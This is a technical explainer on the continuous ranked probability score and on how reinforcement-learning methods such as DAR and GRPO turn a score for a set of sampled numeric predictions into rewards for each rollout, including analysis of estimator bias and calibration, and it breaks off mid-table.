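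For a model that outputs quantiles, doubling the average pinball loss over an even grid of levels, such as the 99 percentiles, therefore approximates the CRPS. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, instead joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and computes the integral exactly. The identity also holds for averages over a dataset, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses it to break the mean CRPS down by quantile level.

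### Two estimates from K samples

With K predictions p₁, …, p_K, averages over the samples replace the expectations. The plain estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k - y| - \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}|p_k - p_l|.$$

The fair estimate, or fair CRPS, divides the double sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K². The double sum includes K terms that compare a prediction with itself, and these are always zero. The plain estimate includes them in its average, which reduces the spread term to (K − 1)/K of its true value on average. The fair estimate averages only over pairs of different samples and is unbiased.

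Park and colleagues illustrate their reward with the predictions 3, 4 and 8 for a target of 5. The errors are 2, 1 and 3, so the mean error is 2. The distances between the predictions are 1, 4 and 5. Each distance appears twice in the double sum, so the sum is 20.

| Estimate | Spread term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20/18 = 1.111 | 0.889 |
| Fair | 20/12 = 1.667 | 0.333 |

The integral form gives the same plain value. F is 1/3 between 3 and 4, and 2/3 between 4 and 8. The squared gap is 1/9 from 3 to 4, 4/9 from 4 to 5, and 1/9 from 5 to 8. Multiplying each squared gap by the width of its interval and adding the results gives 1/9 + 4/9 + 3/9 = 8/9.

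The right estimate depends on what one wants to score. The plain estimate is the exact CRPS of a forecast that puts a third of its probability on each of 3, 4 and 8, while the fair estimate is for scoring the model that produced those numbers. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes this distinction, using the plain estimate to evaluate forecasts and the fair estimate to fine-tune models with fewer samples.

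The plain estimate also improves when the user draws more samples. For a model that has learned the 70/30 split perfectly, the estimate's expected value is 2.1 + 2.1/K, which is 3.15 for two samples, 2.28 for 12 and 2.17 for 32. With two samples, the perfect model scores worse than one that always answers 0, so the plain estimate can favour overconfidence. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair estimate because it compares weather forecasts with different numbers of runs. For a single run, where the fair formula would divide by zero, it drops the spread term and reports the absolute error.

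The fair estimate is right on average but can be misleading for a single set. Let k be the number of predictions at or below the threshold t, and m the number above it. The fair estimate then equals

$$\int_{t<y} \frac{k(k-1)}{K(K-1)}\,dt + \int_{t>y} \frac{m(m-1)}{K(K-1)}\,dt.$$

The integrand is zero where only one prediction lies further out than t, so the outermost prediction on each side of the target can move further away without changing the fair CRPS. The predictions −100, 4 and 800 have the same fair CRPS of 0.333 as 3, 4 and 8, but their plain CRPS is 100.3. Averaging over many sets corrects for this, because a model that produces such extreme values will sometimes produce two on the same side.

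The fair estimate is unbiased only if the predictions are independent draws from one distribution. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied weather forecasts in which this fails because a correction step adjusts each run using the average of all runs. Minimising the fair CRPS then makes the forecasts too wide. When the random differences between runs are small compared with the variation from one forecast to the next, Roberts's formula stretches the spread of a perfectly reliable three-run forecast by a factor of about 2.4. The evaluation of the *GenCast* (2023) weather model uses the plain estimate because the forecasts reuse a limited set of starting conditions, which the fair estimate would not account for. Language model rollouts meet the independence condition for any given input if they are sampled separately, but not if later rollouts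 can depend on earlier ones.

Computing the double sum takes on the order of K² steps. *Context is Key* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting with the help of text, avoids this by sorting the predictions first. If p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest prediction, the fair CRPS is the mean error plus the mean prediction, minus

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(k-1)\,p_{(k)}.$$

For 3, 4 and 8 this gives 2 + 5 − 6.667, which is again 0.333.

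### Vectors and squared distances

A model may have to predict several numbers at once, such as a program's running time and its memory use. The energy score extends the CRPS to this case by measuring distances between vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^{\beta}$$

The energy score is strictly proper for any exponent β between 0 and 2, and it equals the CRPS for single numbers when β = 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is only weakly sensitive to correlations between the predicted quantities. If a model predicted the right distributions for time and memory but missed that the two rise together, its score would be barely worse than if it had captured the correlation.

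The exponent must be below 2. With squared distances, the spread term equals the variance of the answers, so subtracting it removes that variance from the error term. This leaves the RAFT loss, which is proper but not strictly proper.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy score as the training loss for a language model that predicts one vector for each group of several tokens, instead of one token at a time. The model can sample these vectors but cannot compute their probabilities, so it cannot be trained with cross-entropy. Training draws eight vectors per step and averages the spread over distinct pairs, as in the fair CRPS.

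### Comparison with the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, which underlies cross-entropy, is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density, but a set of samples has no density. If the predictions 3, 4 and 8 are treated as the whole distribution, the outcome 5 has a probability of zero and the penalty is infinite. Replacing each sample with a bell curve gives a density, but the score then depends on the width of the curves. In this example, the score is 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1 and 6.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Token probabilities avoid the problem for a language model that writes only digits in a fixed format, but not for one that writes free text. The CRPS can be computed from the sampled numbers alone in both cases.

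Densities cause another problem when outcomes take only certain values, as rounded measurements do. Forecasters can then improve their logarithmic score by placing very tall, narrow spikes on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition, and that scores based on cumulative probabilities avoid it.

The CRPS also takes distance into account. The two models from earlier keep the 70/30 ratio between 0 and 10 but misplace 1% of their probability, one on 11 and the other on 1,000. Both lose 0.01 in cross-entropy. In expected CRPS, the first loses 0.0006 and the second loses 0.0995, about 170 times as much.

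### Rare tails

Even the larger of these losses is small. The second model's expected CRPS is 2.2 instead of 2.1, although its mean is 13 instead of 3. If a forecast moves a share ε of its probability from the true distribution F₁ to a wrong distribution F₂, its expected CRPS rises by

$$\varepsilon^2 \int (F_2 - F_1)^2\,dt.$$

The error in the mean grows in proportion to ε, but the penalty grows in proportion to ε². *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) uses such mixtures to show that a forecast with a much heavier tail than the true distribution can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score.

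A forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true one, even under a CRPS that gives more weight to the tail, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) and *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) show. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends this result to proper scoring rules in general and suggests that scoring a forecast with several rules might expose some of these cases.

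Sampling also makes rare values hard to score, because a value with a probability of 1% appears in only about 11% of sets of 12 rollouts. A good CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts the probabilities of extreme values accurately, which matters to users such as an engineer who reserves enough memory to cover all but one in a thousand runs.

### Units

The CRPS has the same unit as the target. Converting all times from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every score by 1,000 but doesn't change the ranking of the models. Scores for different quantities are not comparable, and Park and colleagues normalise the CRPS within each dataset before reporting it.

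The same property affects averages within a dataset. In the bell-curve example, making a forecast twice as wide as it should be adds about 0.09 ms to the expected penalty if the true standard deviation is 1 ms, and about 9 ms if it is 100 ms. The relative mistake is the same, but the program with the larger standard deviation counts a hundred times as much in the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a remedy by Bolin and Wallin, the scaled CRPS, which divides the error term by the forecast's spread and adds a logarithmic penalty for that spread.

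## How does a score for the whole set become a reward for each prediction?

The CRPS gives one number for a set of K predictions, but GRPO needs a reward for each rollout. The simplest solution is to give every rollout the score of its set, but this fails because every advantage is then zero. In the earlier example, with predictions 3, 4 and 8 and a target of 5, the plain CRPS is 0.889, so all three rollouts get a reward of −0.889. The group mean is also −0.889, and subtracting it from each reward leaves zero.

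*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) states as a lemma that if all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because that is zero too, and the small constant that software adds to the denominator only prevents division by zero. In a ten-step pilot run that gave every rollout in a group the same reward, the logged gradient was zero at every step.

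The shared score does contain information about the individual answers. If S is the score of the set, the gradient of its expected value is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\Big[S \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid x)\Big].$$

Without centring, the shared reward would therefore push the model in the right direction on average. But the estimate would be very noisy, since each answer would become more or less likely according to a score that depends mostly on the other K − 1 answers. Centring normally reduces such noise, but here it also removes the signal.

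Arabi and colleagues also tried sampling 256 rollouts for one prompt, dividing them into four subgroups of 64, and giving each rollout its subgroup's score minus the mean of the four scores. The advantages are then no longer all zero, but they take at most four different values, and training makes a good rollout less likely if its subgroup scored below the mean.

Their score was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They prove that this training minimises the expected distance between the target and 64 draws from the model, rather than the distance between the target and the model itself. Even a perfect model has a positive expected distance on 64 draws, and for some targets a model that never produces the rare outcomes scores better than a perfect one. A fair CRPS for each subgroup would avoid this bias but would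 assign credit just as coarsely.

### The DAR algorithm

DAR rewards each prediction for the difference it makes to the score of the set. For every input, the training of Park and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. The model writes K answers independently of each other.
2. The parser reads a number p from each answer. The prompt tells the model to put its estimate in a box, with nothing else inside it.
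3. The software computes the set's score S, which is minus the plain CRPS.
4. It removes prediction k, computes the score S₋ₖ of the remaining K − 1 predictions, and repeats this for every k.
5. Rollout k receives the reward R = S − S₋ₖ.
6. GRPO turns the K rewards into advantages and updates the model, as it would with any other reward.

In the example, S is −0.889. Without the 3, the predictions 4 and 8 have a CRPS of 1, so the reward for 3 is −0.889 + 1 = 0.111. Removing either the 4 or the 8 leaves a set with a CRPS of 1.25, so each gets a reward of 0.361.

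The method needs no additional network, and it uses the same rollouts as a pointwise reward. With K = 12, Park and colleagues measured 83 milliseconds of reward computation in a training step of 207.9 seconds, or 0.04%. The squared-error reward took about 15 milliseconds. With K = 48, the reward computation took 302 milliseconds. The number of pairs of predictions grows 17-fold, from 66 to 1,128, but the computation time grows less because part of it is fixed overhead. A larger K lengthens training mainly because the model has to generate more answers.

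An answer without a readable number has no distance to the target or to the other predictions, so the CRPS cannot score it. Park and colleagues give such answers a penalty that depends on the training method. For the squared-error baseline, the penalty is the lowest reward in the batch.

The size of the penalty also affects the valid answers by changing the group mean. Suppose a fourth rollout in the example is invalid and receives −1. The centred advantages of 3, 4 and 8 are then 0.153, 0.403 and 0.403, so training makes even the 3 more likely, although it scored below the average of the valid predictions. This matters mostly early in training, before the model has learned the format.

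### What the difference amounts to

The reward has a simple form once the terms that all rollouts share are set aside. Let E be the sum of the K absolute errors, T the sum of the distances over all ordered pairs, and Dₖ the sum of the distances from prediction k to the others. Removing prediction k takes |pₖ − y| out of E. It takes 2Dₖ out of T, because each distance appears there twice. The two scores are therefore

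$$S = -\frac{E}{K} + \frac{T}{2K^2}, \qquad S_{-k} = -\frac{E - |p_k - y|}{K-1} + \frac{T - 2D_k}{2(K-1)^2}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting everything that depends on k gives

$$R_k = C + \frac{1}{K-1}\Big[-|p_k - y| + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \ne k} |p_k - p_l|\Big].$$

C depends only on S, E, T and K, so it is the same for every rollout in the group, and centring removes it. The bracket then contains the prediction's average distance from the other predictions minus its error. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the factor 1/(K − 1) cancels.

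The table applies this to the example. The last column gives the centred advantages under the pointwise squared-error reward.

| Prediction | Error | Average distance from the others | Bracket | DAR reward | DAR advantage | Squared-error advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.111 | −0.167 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.361 | 0.083 | 3.667 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.361 | 0.083 | −4.333 |

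Squared error makes 3 more likely and 8 much less likely, because 8 is the furthest from the target. DAR makes 8 slightly more likely, because it is the only prediction above the target, and makes 3 less likely, because 4 is also below the target and closer to it.

Under DAR, a prediction that is too far from the target gets a negative advantage. If the third prediction is changed from 8 to any number p that is at least 5, its bracket is always 1.5, because moving p further from the target also moves it further from 3 and 4 by the same amount. But the brackets of 3 and 4 grow with their distance from p, which raises the group mean. The centred advantage of p is (8.5 − p)/6, which is 0.583 for a prediction of 5, zero for 8.5 and about −132 for 800.

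Whether a prediction becomes more or less likely depends on its reward relative to the group, not on the sign of its raw reward. The method's project page, *Distribution-Aware Reward* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026), says that harmful or redundant predictions get a negative reward. In the example, however, 3 is the most redundant prediction and its reward is positive. The plain CRPS tends to improve with each additional sample, so raw rewards are positive on average for any model whose answers vary.

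### The link to the gradient of the CRPS

The bracket is an estimate of how the model's CRPS changes when one answer becomes more likely. Written with the model's probabilities P(v), the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P, y) = \sum_v P(v)\,|v-y| - \frac{1}{2}\sum_u\sum_v P(u)P(v)\,|u-v|.$$

Its derivative with respect to P(v), with the sign reversed because lower scores are better, is

$$-\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial P(v)} = -|v-y| + \sum_u P(u)\,|v-u|.$$

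The factor of one half cancels because each pair appears twice in the double sum. The last term is the average distance from v to the model's answers. The other K − 1 predictions are independent draws from the model, so their average distance from pₖ is an unbiased estimate of that term. If each rollout's reward is its bracketed expression, the expected policy gradient before centring is therefore exactly the gradient of the negative CRPS.

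The target that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3 shows how this reward keeps the model's answers spread out. The table gives the bracketed term for each answer, averaged over the outcomes and the model's other answers.

| Model's probability of 10 | Bracket for answering 0 | Bracket for answering 10 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | 2 | 10 becomes more likely |
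| 30% (correct) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 0 becomes more likely |

An absolute-error reward would always make 0 the better answer, whereas DAR rewards an answer less as it becomes more common. The resulting balance between answers is exact only before GRPO centres and normalises the rewards, which shifts the balance somewhat when K is small.

In *SetPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same leave-one-out difference a few months before DAR, with a measure of diversity instead of the CRPS. They also worked out how their measure changes when a small amount of probability moves to one answer. The leave-one-out difference is a finite version of this change, since adding one prediction to K − 1 others moves 1/K of the distribution's probability onto that prediction's value.

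### The ordinary leave-one-out baseline

DAR is easy to confuse with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an older method with a similar name. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, which treats a complete answer as a single action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO to language models and found that it consistently outperformed PPO, the more complex algorithm then standard for learning from human preferences. Each rollout's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

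$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(R_k - \bar R\big).$$

The right-hand side shows that RLOO is group-mean centring multiplied by a constant. It therefore doesn't help when all rollouts share one score, because each rollout's reward equals the average of the others and every advantage is zero. With the squared-error reward, the predictions 3, 4 and 8 get advantages of 1, 5.5 and −6.5, which are 1.5 times the centred values above. The 8 still gets no credit for being on the other side of the target.

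RLOO rewards each answer separately and uses the other answers only as a baseline, whereas in DAR the other answers help determine the reward itself. Both methods subtract a quantity computed without rollout k, which does not change the expected gradient for that rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the reason the RLOO baseline is exactly unbiased. Park and colleagues use the same argument for S₋ₖ, so S − S₋ₖ gives an unbiased gradient of the expected set score.

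GRPO then subtracts the group mean from the DAR rewards, and the argument doesn't cover this step. Every other rollout's DAR reward depends on prediction k, so the group mean depends on prediction k even when rollout k's own reward is left out.

The software treats the rewards as constants during the update. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes an RLOO implementation that passes no gradient through the rewards or the baselines. This also works for DAR, because the update needs only K numbers from the reward computation and no derivative of the CRPS or the parser.

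### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues solve a related problem in which the target is a distribution. The prompt describes a distribution over finitely many outcomes, such as a biased coin flip, and the model has to draw one outcome from it. A pointwise reward can't score that draw because no single draw is right or wrong.

Their starting point is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions based on a measure of similarity between outcomes. If two outcomes have a similarity of 1 when they are identical and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD between the model's probabilities π(x) and the target probabilities q(x) is

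$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_x \big(\pi(x) - q(x)\big)^2.$$

Reversing the sign of its derivative with respect to π(x) gives 2(q(x) − π(x)). The training software does not know π(x), so it uses the share of the other K − 1 rollouts that produced the same outcome. The result is the witness advantage:

$$A_k = 2\big(q(x_k) - \hat p_{-k}(x_k)\big).$$

The name comes from the MMD's witness function, which is proportional to π(x) − q(x). An outcome's advantage is positive if it appears too rarely among the other rollouts and negative if it appears too often.

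This is the same construction as the DAR bracket with a different measure of similarity. In both cases, the advantage has the form

$$2\,\big[\text{average similarity to the target} - \text{average similarity to the other rollouts}\big].$$

With exact matching, these averages are q(x) and the leave-one-out frequency. If similarity is minus the distance between two numbers and the target is one observed value y, the formula gives twice the DAR bracket. Arabi and colleagues describe DAR's credit as a difference between two group scores and their own as a closed-form expression, but DAR also has a closed form after centring.

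Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update with the witness advantage exactly follows the negative gradient of the squared MMD for any group of at least two rollouts. As with DAR, they use these advantages as rewards in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. The subtraction adds a term of weight 1/K that pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. If the model can represent any distribution and K is at least 3, this term moves the optimum by at most 1/(K − 2) in total variation distance, or 0.016 for K = 64.

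Leaving out the rollout's own outcome matters because a rollout always matches itself, and counting that match would nearly double the weight of the concentrating term after centring. In DAR, the plain CRPS also compares each prediction with itself, but the bracketed term averages over only the other K − 1 predictions.

In the paper's example, three of six rollouts produced outcome a, one produced b, one produced c, and one was invalid. The target probabilities for a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The values below have not yet been centred.

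| Outcome | Rollouts | Target | Witness advantage | With the rollout itself counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| c | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| invalid | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

For each rollout with outcome a, two of the other five have the same outcome. Their share of 0.4 is below the target of 0.5, so the advantage is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Invalid answers need no special penalty because they count as an outcome with a target probability of zero. A single invalid rollout gets 0 because none of the others is invalid, and centring then makes its advantage −0.27.

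The size of the mismatch matters as well as its direction. Arabi and colleagues also analysed a reward that keeps only the sign of the witness advantage, which corresponds to the total variation distance. It works while the model is far from the target but fails for rare outcomes. With 64 rollouts, a single appearance among the other 63 gives an outcome a share of 1/63, or 1.6%. If the outcome's target probability is 0.1%, the sign therefore depends only on whether it appeared among the others. Its expected reward stays positive until the model gives it a probability of about 1.1%, eleven times the target.

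### Rewards for rare answers

Some earlier methods used comparisons within the group to encourage variety, without any observed value to aim at. Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), which Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, trains a model to choose evenly among valid options. If a list has L valid items and a share f of the valid rollouts chose the same item as rollout k, the reward is

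$$R_k = 1 - \Big(f - \frac{1}{L}\Big).$$

Invalid answers get −1. For the six rollouts above, GAPO would give 0.73 to each a and 1.13 to b and to c, because its target is a third for each item, whatever target the prompt states. Arabi and colleagues point out that f includes the rollout being scored, so it is a biased estimate of the model's probability for that item.

GAPO made models' answers more varied, as intended. Anschel and colleagues first asked ChatGPT-4o 100 times to select a country from a list, and it chose Japan 75 times. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on lists of 4 to 12 items. On ten test lists from categories absent from the training data, the trained models chose almost evenly among the items. When asked for an item without a list, such as any city in the world, the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers in 500 attempts, compared with 24 before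 training. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 67.5% to 65.6%.

Frequencies are a poor basis for rewarding numerical predictions. The answers 3, 4 and 8 each appear once, as would 3, 4 and 800, so in both cases GAPO would give equal rewards and centring would again leave no signal. The reward doesn't use the observed value, and it favours an even spread over all valid numbers, which is almost never the right forecast.

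SetPO accounts for how similar answers are to each other. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, measures how close the answer is to the rest of the group, and calculates how much the group's diversity changes when that answer is left out. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiply this change by a chosen weight and add it to the advantage that GRPO computes from correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8% with SetPO.

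Diversity helps there because a problem can have several valid solutions, and a model that explores more widely finds more of them. The weight on diversity is chosen by tuning. In the CRPS, the weight on the expected distance between two predictions must be one half, because only that value makes the true distribution optimal.

### Differentiating through the samples

Credit assignment is unnecessary if the predictions are differentiable functions of the model's parameters. The derivative of the set's score then indicates directly how each prediction should move. For the fair CRPS, it is

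$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial p_k} = \frac{1}{K}\Big[\mathrm{sign}(p_k - y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\ne k}\mathrm{sign}(p_k - p_l)\Big].$$

For the predictions 3, 4 and 8, the derivatives are 0, −1/3 and 0, so a small training step would raise the 4 toward the target and leave the 3 and the 8 unchanged. Reinforcement learning can only change how likely the model is to write an answer again, so it can't move the answer itself in this way.

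WeatherCraft, a weather model that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, uses this direct route even though it generates tokens. The model writes 37,800 tokens for each day of the forecast. A decoder then turns them into maps of 69 weather variables, such as temperature and wind at different heights. For the fair-CRPS training, the model produces two independent forecasts, and the loss is

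$$L = \frac{1}{2}\big[d(X_1, X) + d(X_2, X) - d(X_1, X_2)\big],$$

where X₁ and X₂ are the forecasts, X is the observed weather, and d is the average absolute difference over the maps. This is the fair CRPS for K = 2, averaged over variables and locations.

Sampling a token has no derivative, so WeatherCraft uses the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest result, which produces an ordinary random sample. When it computes the gradient, it treats the sampled token as a weighted mixture of all tokens, which changes smoothly with the scores. The gradient can then pass from the maps back through the decoder and all the tokens of each forecast day. As Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the gradient is biased, because the forecast uses one token and the gradient uses a mixture.

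Training with the method on one-day and then two-day forecasts still improved forecasts well beyond those horizons. The fair CRPS of eight-member forecasts, for which lower is better, fell from 0.1526 to 0.1441 at five days and from 0.2476 to 0.2421 at fifteen days. GenCast, a slower model that doesn't use tokens, scored 0.2400 at fifteen days.

The same researchers did use GRPO for other goals, such as predicting extremes of sea temperature. In that task, a separate ocean model processes the forecast, and the score then counts correct and false alarms. That score has no useful derivative, and differentiating through the ocean model would take a lot of computation. Each forecast received its own reward, so the researchers did not have to divide up a set's score.

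Ordinary text generation has no smooth path from tokens to values. WeatherCraft's tokens stand for fixed points in a space of numbers, and its decoder can process a point between two of them. A parser reads characters, so it can't read a mixture of "7" and "8" as 7.5. In free text, a token's effect on the prediction also depends on everything around it, because the same token can be part of the answer, an exponent or a sentence before the number.

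If a model's output is restricted, for example to a single digit from 1 to 5, the software can read the probability of each digit, insert the five probabilities into the formula for CRPS(P, y) and differentiate it exactly, without drawing samples. A model that writes free text has too many possible outputs for this, so training has to use the policy gradient, which gives a noisier signal but works with any parser.

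## Is the true distribution really the optimum of this training?

The true distribution is not quite the optimum of this training. It minimises the expected CRPS, but DAR instead scores K samples at a time, and GRPO then centres the rewards and divides them by their standard deviation. These steps shift the optimum, usually toward a distribution that is too narrow. Most training inputs also have only one recorded outcome, which a model can memorise. Park and colleagues present DAR as a practical way of assigning credit and do not guarantee that it recovers the true distribution.

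### The spread factor

Using a finite number of rollouts puts the wrong weight on the spread term of the CRPS. Suppose that training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}|p - y| - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|p - p'|,$$

where p and p′ are two independent answers from the model. The multiplier λ is the spread factor. At λ = 1 the expression is the CRPS. At λ = 0 only the absolute error is left, and the model does best by always answering the median. Values in between favour a distribution with some spread, but too little.

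The plain CRPS of K predictions has a spread factor of (K − 1)/K on average. Park and colleagues calculate this factor and describe their objective as slightly conservative about spread, with a bias that vanishes as K grows. If training used the rewards S − S₋ₖ unchanged, this would be the only bias, and the factor at K = 12 would be 0.917.

GRPO subtracts the group mean first, which lowers the factor further because the other rollouts' rewards also depend on prediction k. An unusual answer increases the other predictions' average distances and therefore their rewards. This raises the group mean that GRPO subtracts from the unusual answer's own reward.

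The size of the effect follows from the bracketed form of the reward, which is a prediction's average distance from the others minus its error. Let M be the expected error of an answer and W the expected distance between two answers. A rollout's own bracket contributes −∇M + ½∇W to the expected update. Each of the other K − 1 brackets includes the distance to prediction k with a weight of 1/(K − 1), so together they contribute another ½∇W. The group mean is the sum of all K brackets divided by K. After its subtraction, the expected update is

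$$-\nabla M + \tfrac12\nabla W - \frac1K\Big(-\nabla M + \tfrac12\nabla W + \tfrac12\nabla W\Big) = -\frac{K-1}{K}\,\nabla\Big(M - \frac12\cdot\frac{K-2}{K-1}\,W\Big).$$

The spread factor is therefore (K − 2)/(K − 1), or 0.909 at K = 12. This replaces the plain CRPS's factor rather than multiplying it, because centring also removes the part of the reward that all rollouts share, which contained the original bias.

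Arabi and colleagues prove a formula for their witness advantage that contains the same factor. Their squared distance consists of a term for how often two of the model's draws match, a term for how often a draw matches the target, and a constant. Collecting terms in their result shows that centring multiplies the first term by (K − 2)/(K − 1) relative to the second. They confirmed the formula by enumerating every possible group for three outcomes and small K. RLOO has the same bias when applied to rewards like these, because it only multiplies the centred rewards by a constant.

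In the example where the target is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, training should not shift a model that already gives these answers in the right proportions toward either answer. With K = 12, however, the average centred bracket is 0.10 for answering 0 and −0.23 for answering 10, so training makes the more common answer, 0, even more common.

### Where the biased training leads

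Park and colleagues do not derive the distribution that this objective favours, but it follows from the integral form of the CRPS. The result holds for a model that can represent any distribution, trained without clipping, a KL penalty or standard-deviation normalisation. Let F(t) and G(t) again be the model's and the true probability of a value of at most t. At each threshold the objective is

$$F + G - 2FG - \lambda F(1-F).$$

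This is a parabola in F, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$F = \frac12 + \frac{G - \frac12}{\lambda}.$$

Where the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best F is 0 or 1, respectively. So the optimum removes a probability of 1/(2(K − 1)) from each end of the true distribution and rescales the rest.

For a continuous outcome, the actual coverage of any central prediction interval is its nominal coverage multiplied by λ. For example, the model's 5% quantile lies where the true cumulative probability is ½ − 0.45λ, and its 95% quantile lies where it is ½ + 0.45λ, so the nominal 90% interval contains a fraction 0.9λ of the outcomes.

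| K | Spread factor | Cut from each end | Coverage of a 90% interval | Width of a bell curve, relative to the true one | 70/30 target becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 16.7% | 60.0% | 0.52 | 80/20 |
| 12 | 0.909 | 4.5% | 81.8% | 0.80 | 72/28 |
| 24 | 0.957 | 2.2% | 86.1% | 0.88 | 70.9/29.1 |
| 64 | 0.984 | 0.8% | 88.6% | 0.95 | 70.3/29.7 |

The column on bell curves compares standard deviations. At K = 12, the value in DAR's main experiments, the model's standard deviation would be a fifth too small. With two rollouts, the spread factor is zero, and the model does best by always answering the median.

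The error is largest for rare outcomes at the edge of the range. If a program usually uses little memory but uses a lot in 4% of cases, the optimal model at K = 12 never predicts the large value. If the program uses a lot in 5% of cases, the model predicts the large value in 0.5% of its answers, a tenth as often as it should.

These errors barely affect the CRPS. Changing the 70/30 split to 72/28 raises the expected CRPS from 2.100 to 2.104. The model would seem nearly perfect judged by this score alone, even though its 90% intervals for continuous outcomes missed almost twice as many outcomes as they should.

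With two possible values, the witness advantage and DAR have the same optimum. With more values, their optima can differ from the true distribution in opposite directions, because the CRPS accounts for the distance between values and the witness advantage does not. Suppose the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. At K = 12, DAR raises the probability of the middle value to 0.22 because it is closest to the other two, while the witness advantage lowers it to 0.187 because it is the rarest. Arabi and colleagues also simulated their centred training for 45 target distributions. Every probability came within 0.003 of the predicted optimum, and the remaining gap was still shrinking.

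The DAR paper has no comparable simulation, and its coverage results do not test the prediction of 81.8%, because Park and colleagues rescaled the spreads of all models before measuring coverage. Real training also has a KL penalty, which pulls the width toward that of the starting model, and it stops before reaching any optimum. The table therefore shows which direction the training pushes the model, not the coverage a particular model will have.

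### Removing the bias with the fair CRPS

The remedy is to compute both S and S₋ₖ with the fair CRPS, which averages the spread over distinct pairs only. Apart from terms that all rollouts share, the reward is then

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\Big[-|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{K-2}\sum_{l\ne k}|p_k-p_l|\Big].$$

The sum has K − 1 terms, but the formula divides it by K − 2. This makes the spread part larger by a factor of (K − 1)/(K − 2), the inverse of the spread factor after centring. This removes the bias for every K of at least 3, but with two rollouts the formula would divide by zero. In code, the correction at K = 12 multiplies each prediction's average distance from the others by 1.1.

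This solution also follows from the algebra and is not among the variants that Park and colleagues tested. Its drawback, which doesn't show in the average, is that a prediction far above the target can earn as much as an exact one. For the predictions 3, 4 and 8 and a target of 5, the centred rewards are −0.333, −0.333 and 0.667, compared with −0.167, 0.083 and 0.083 under the plain CRPS. If the model answers 800 instead of 8, the centred reward for that answer is still 0.667, the same as for an answer of exactly 5, whereas the plain CRPS would give 800 about −132.

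In larger groups too, a prediction that is alone on its side of the target gets the same advantage at any distance. Wild answers get the right penalty only on average, so a model that occasionally writes a wrong exponent would get a noisy and mostly delayed correction. The plain CRPS penalises such answers immediately, but it makes the intervals too narrow. A larger K reduces this bias and keeps the immediate penalty, but the model has to generate more answers.

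The bias comes from centring the rewards, not from having few samples as such. WeatherCraft, the weather model that differentiates through its samples, trains on only two forecasts at a time, but its spread factor is 1 because it follows the gradient of the fair CRPS directly and subtracts no group mean.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation mutes surprises

Dividing the centred rewards by their standard deviation can distort the distribution much more than a finite K does. The table shows the bracketed rewards for the predictions 3, 4 and 8 with two outcomes.

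| Outcome | Centred rewards of 3, 4 and 8 | Standard deviation | Advantages after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.33, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.236 | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |
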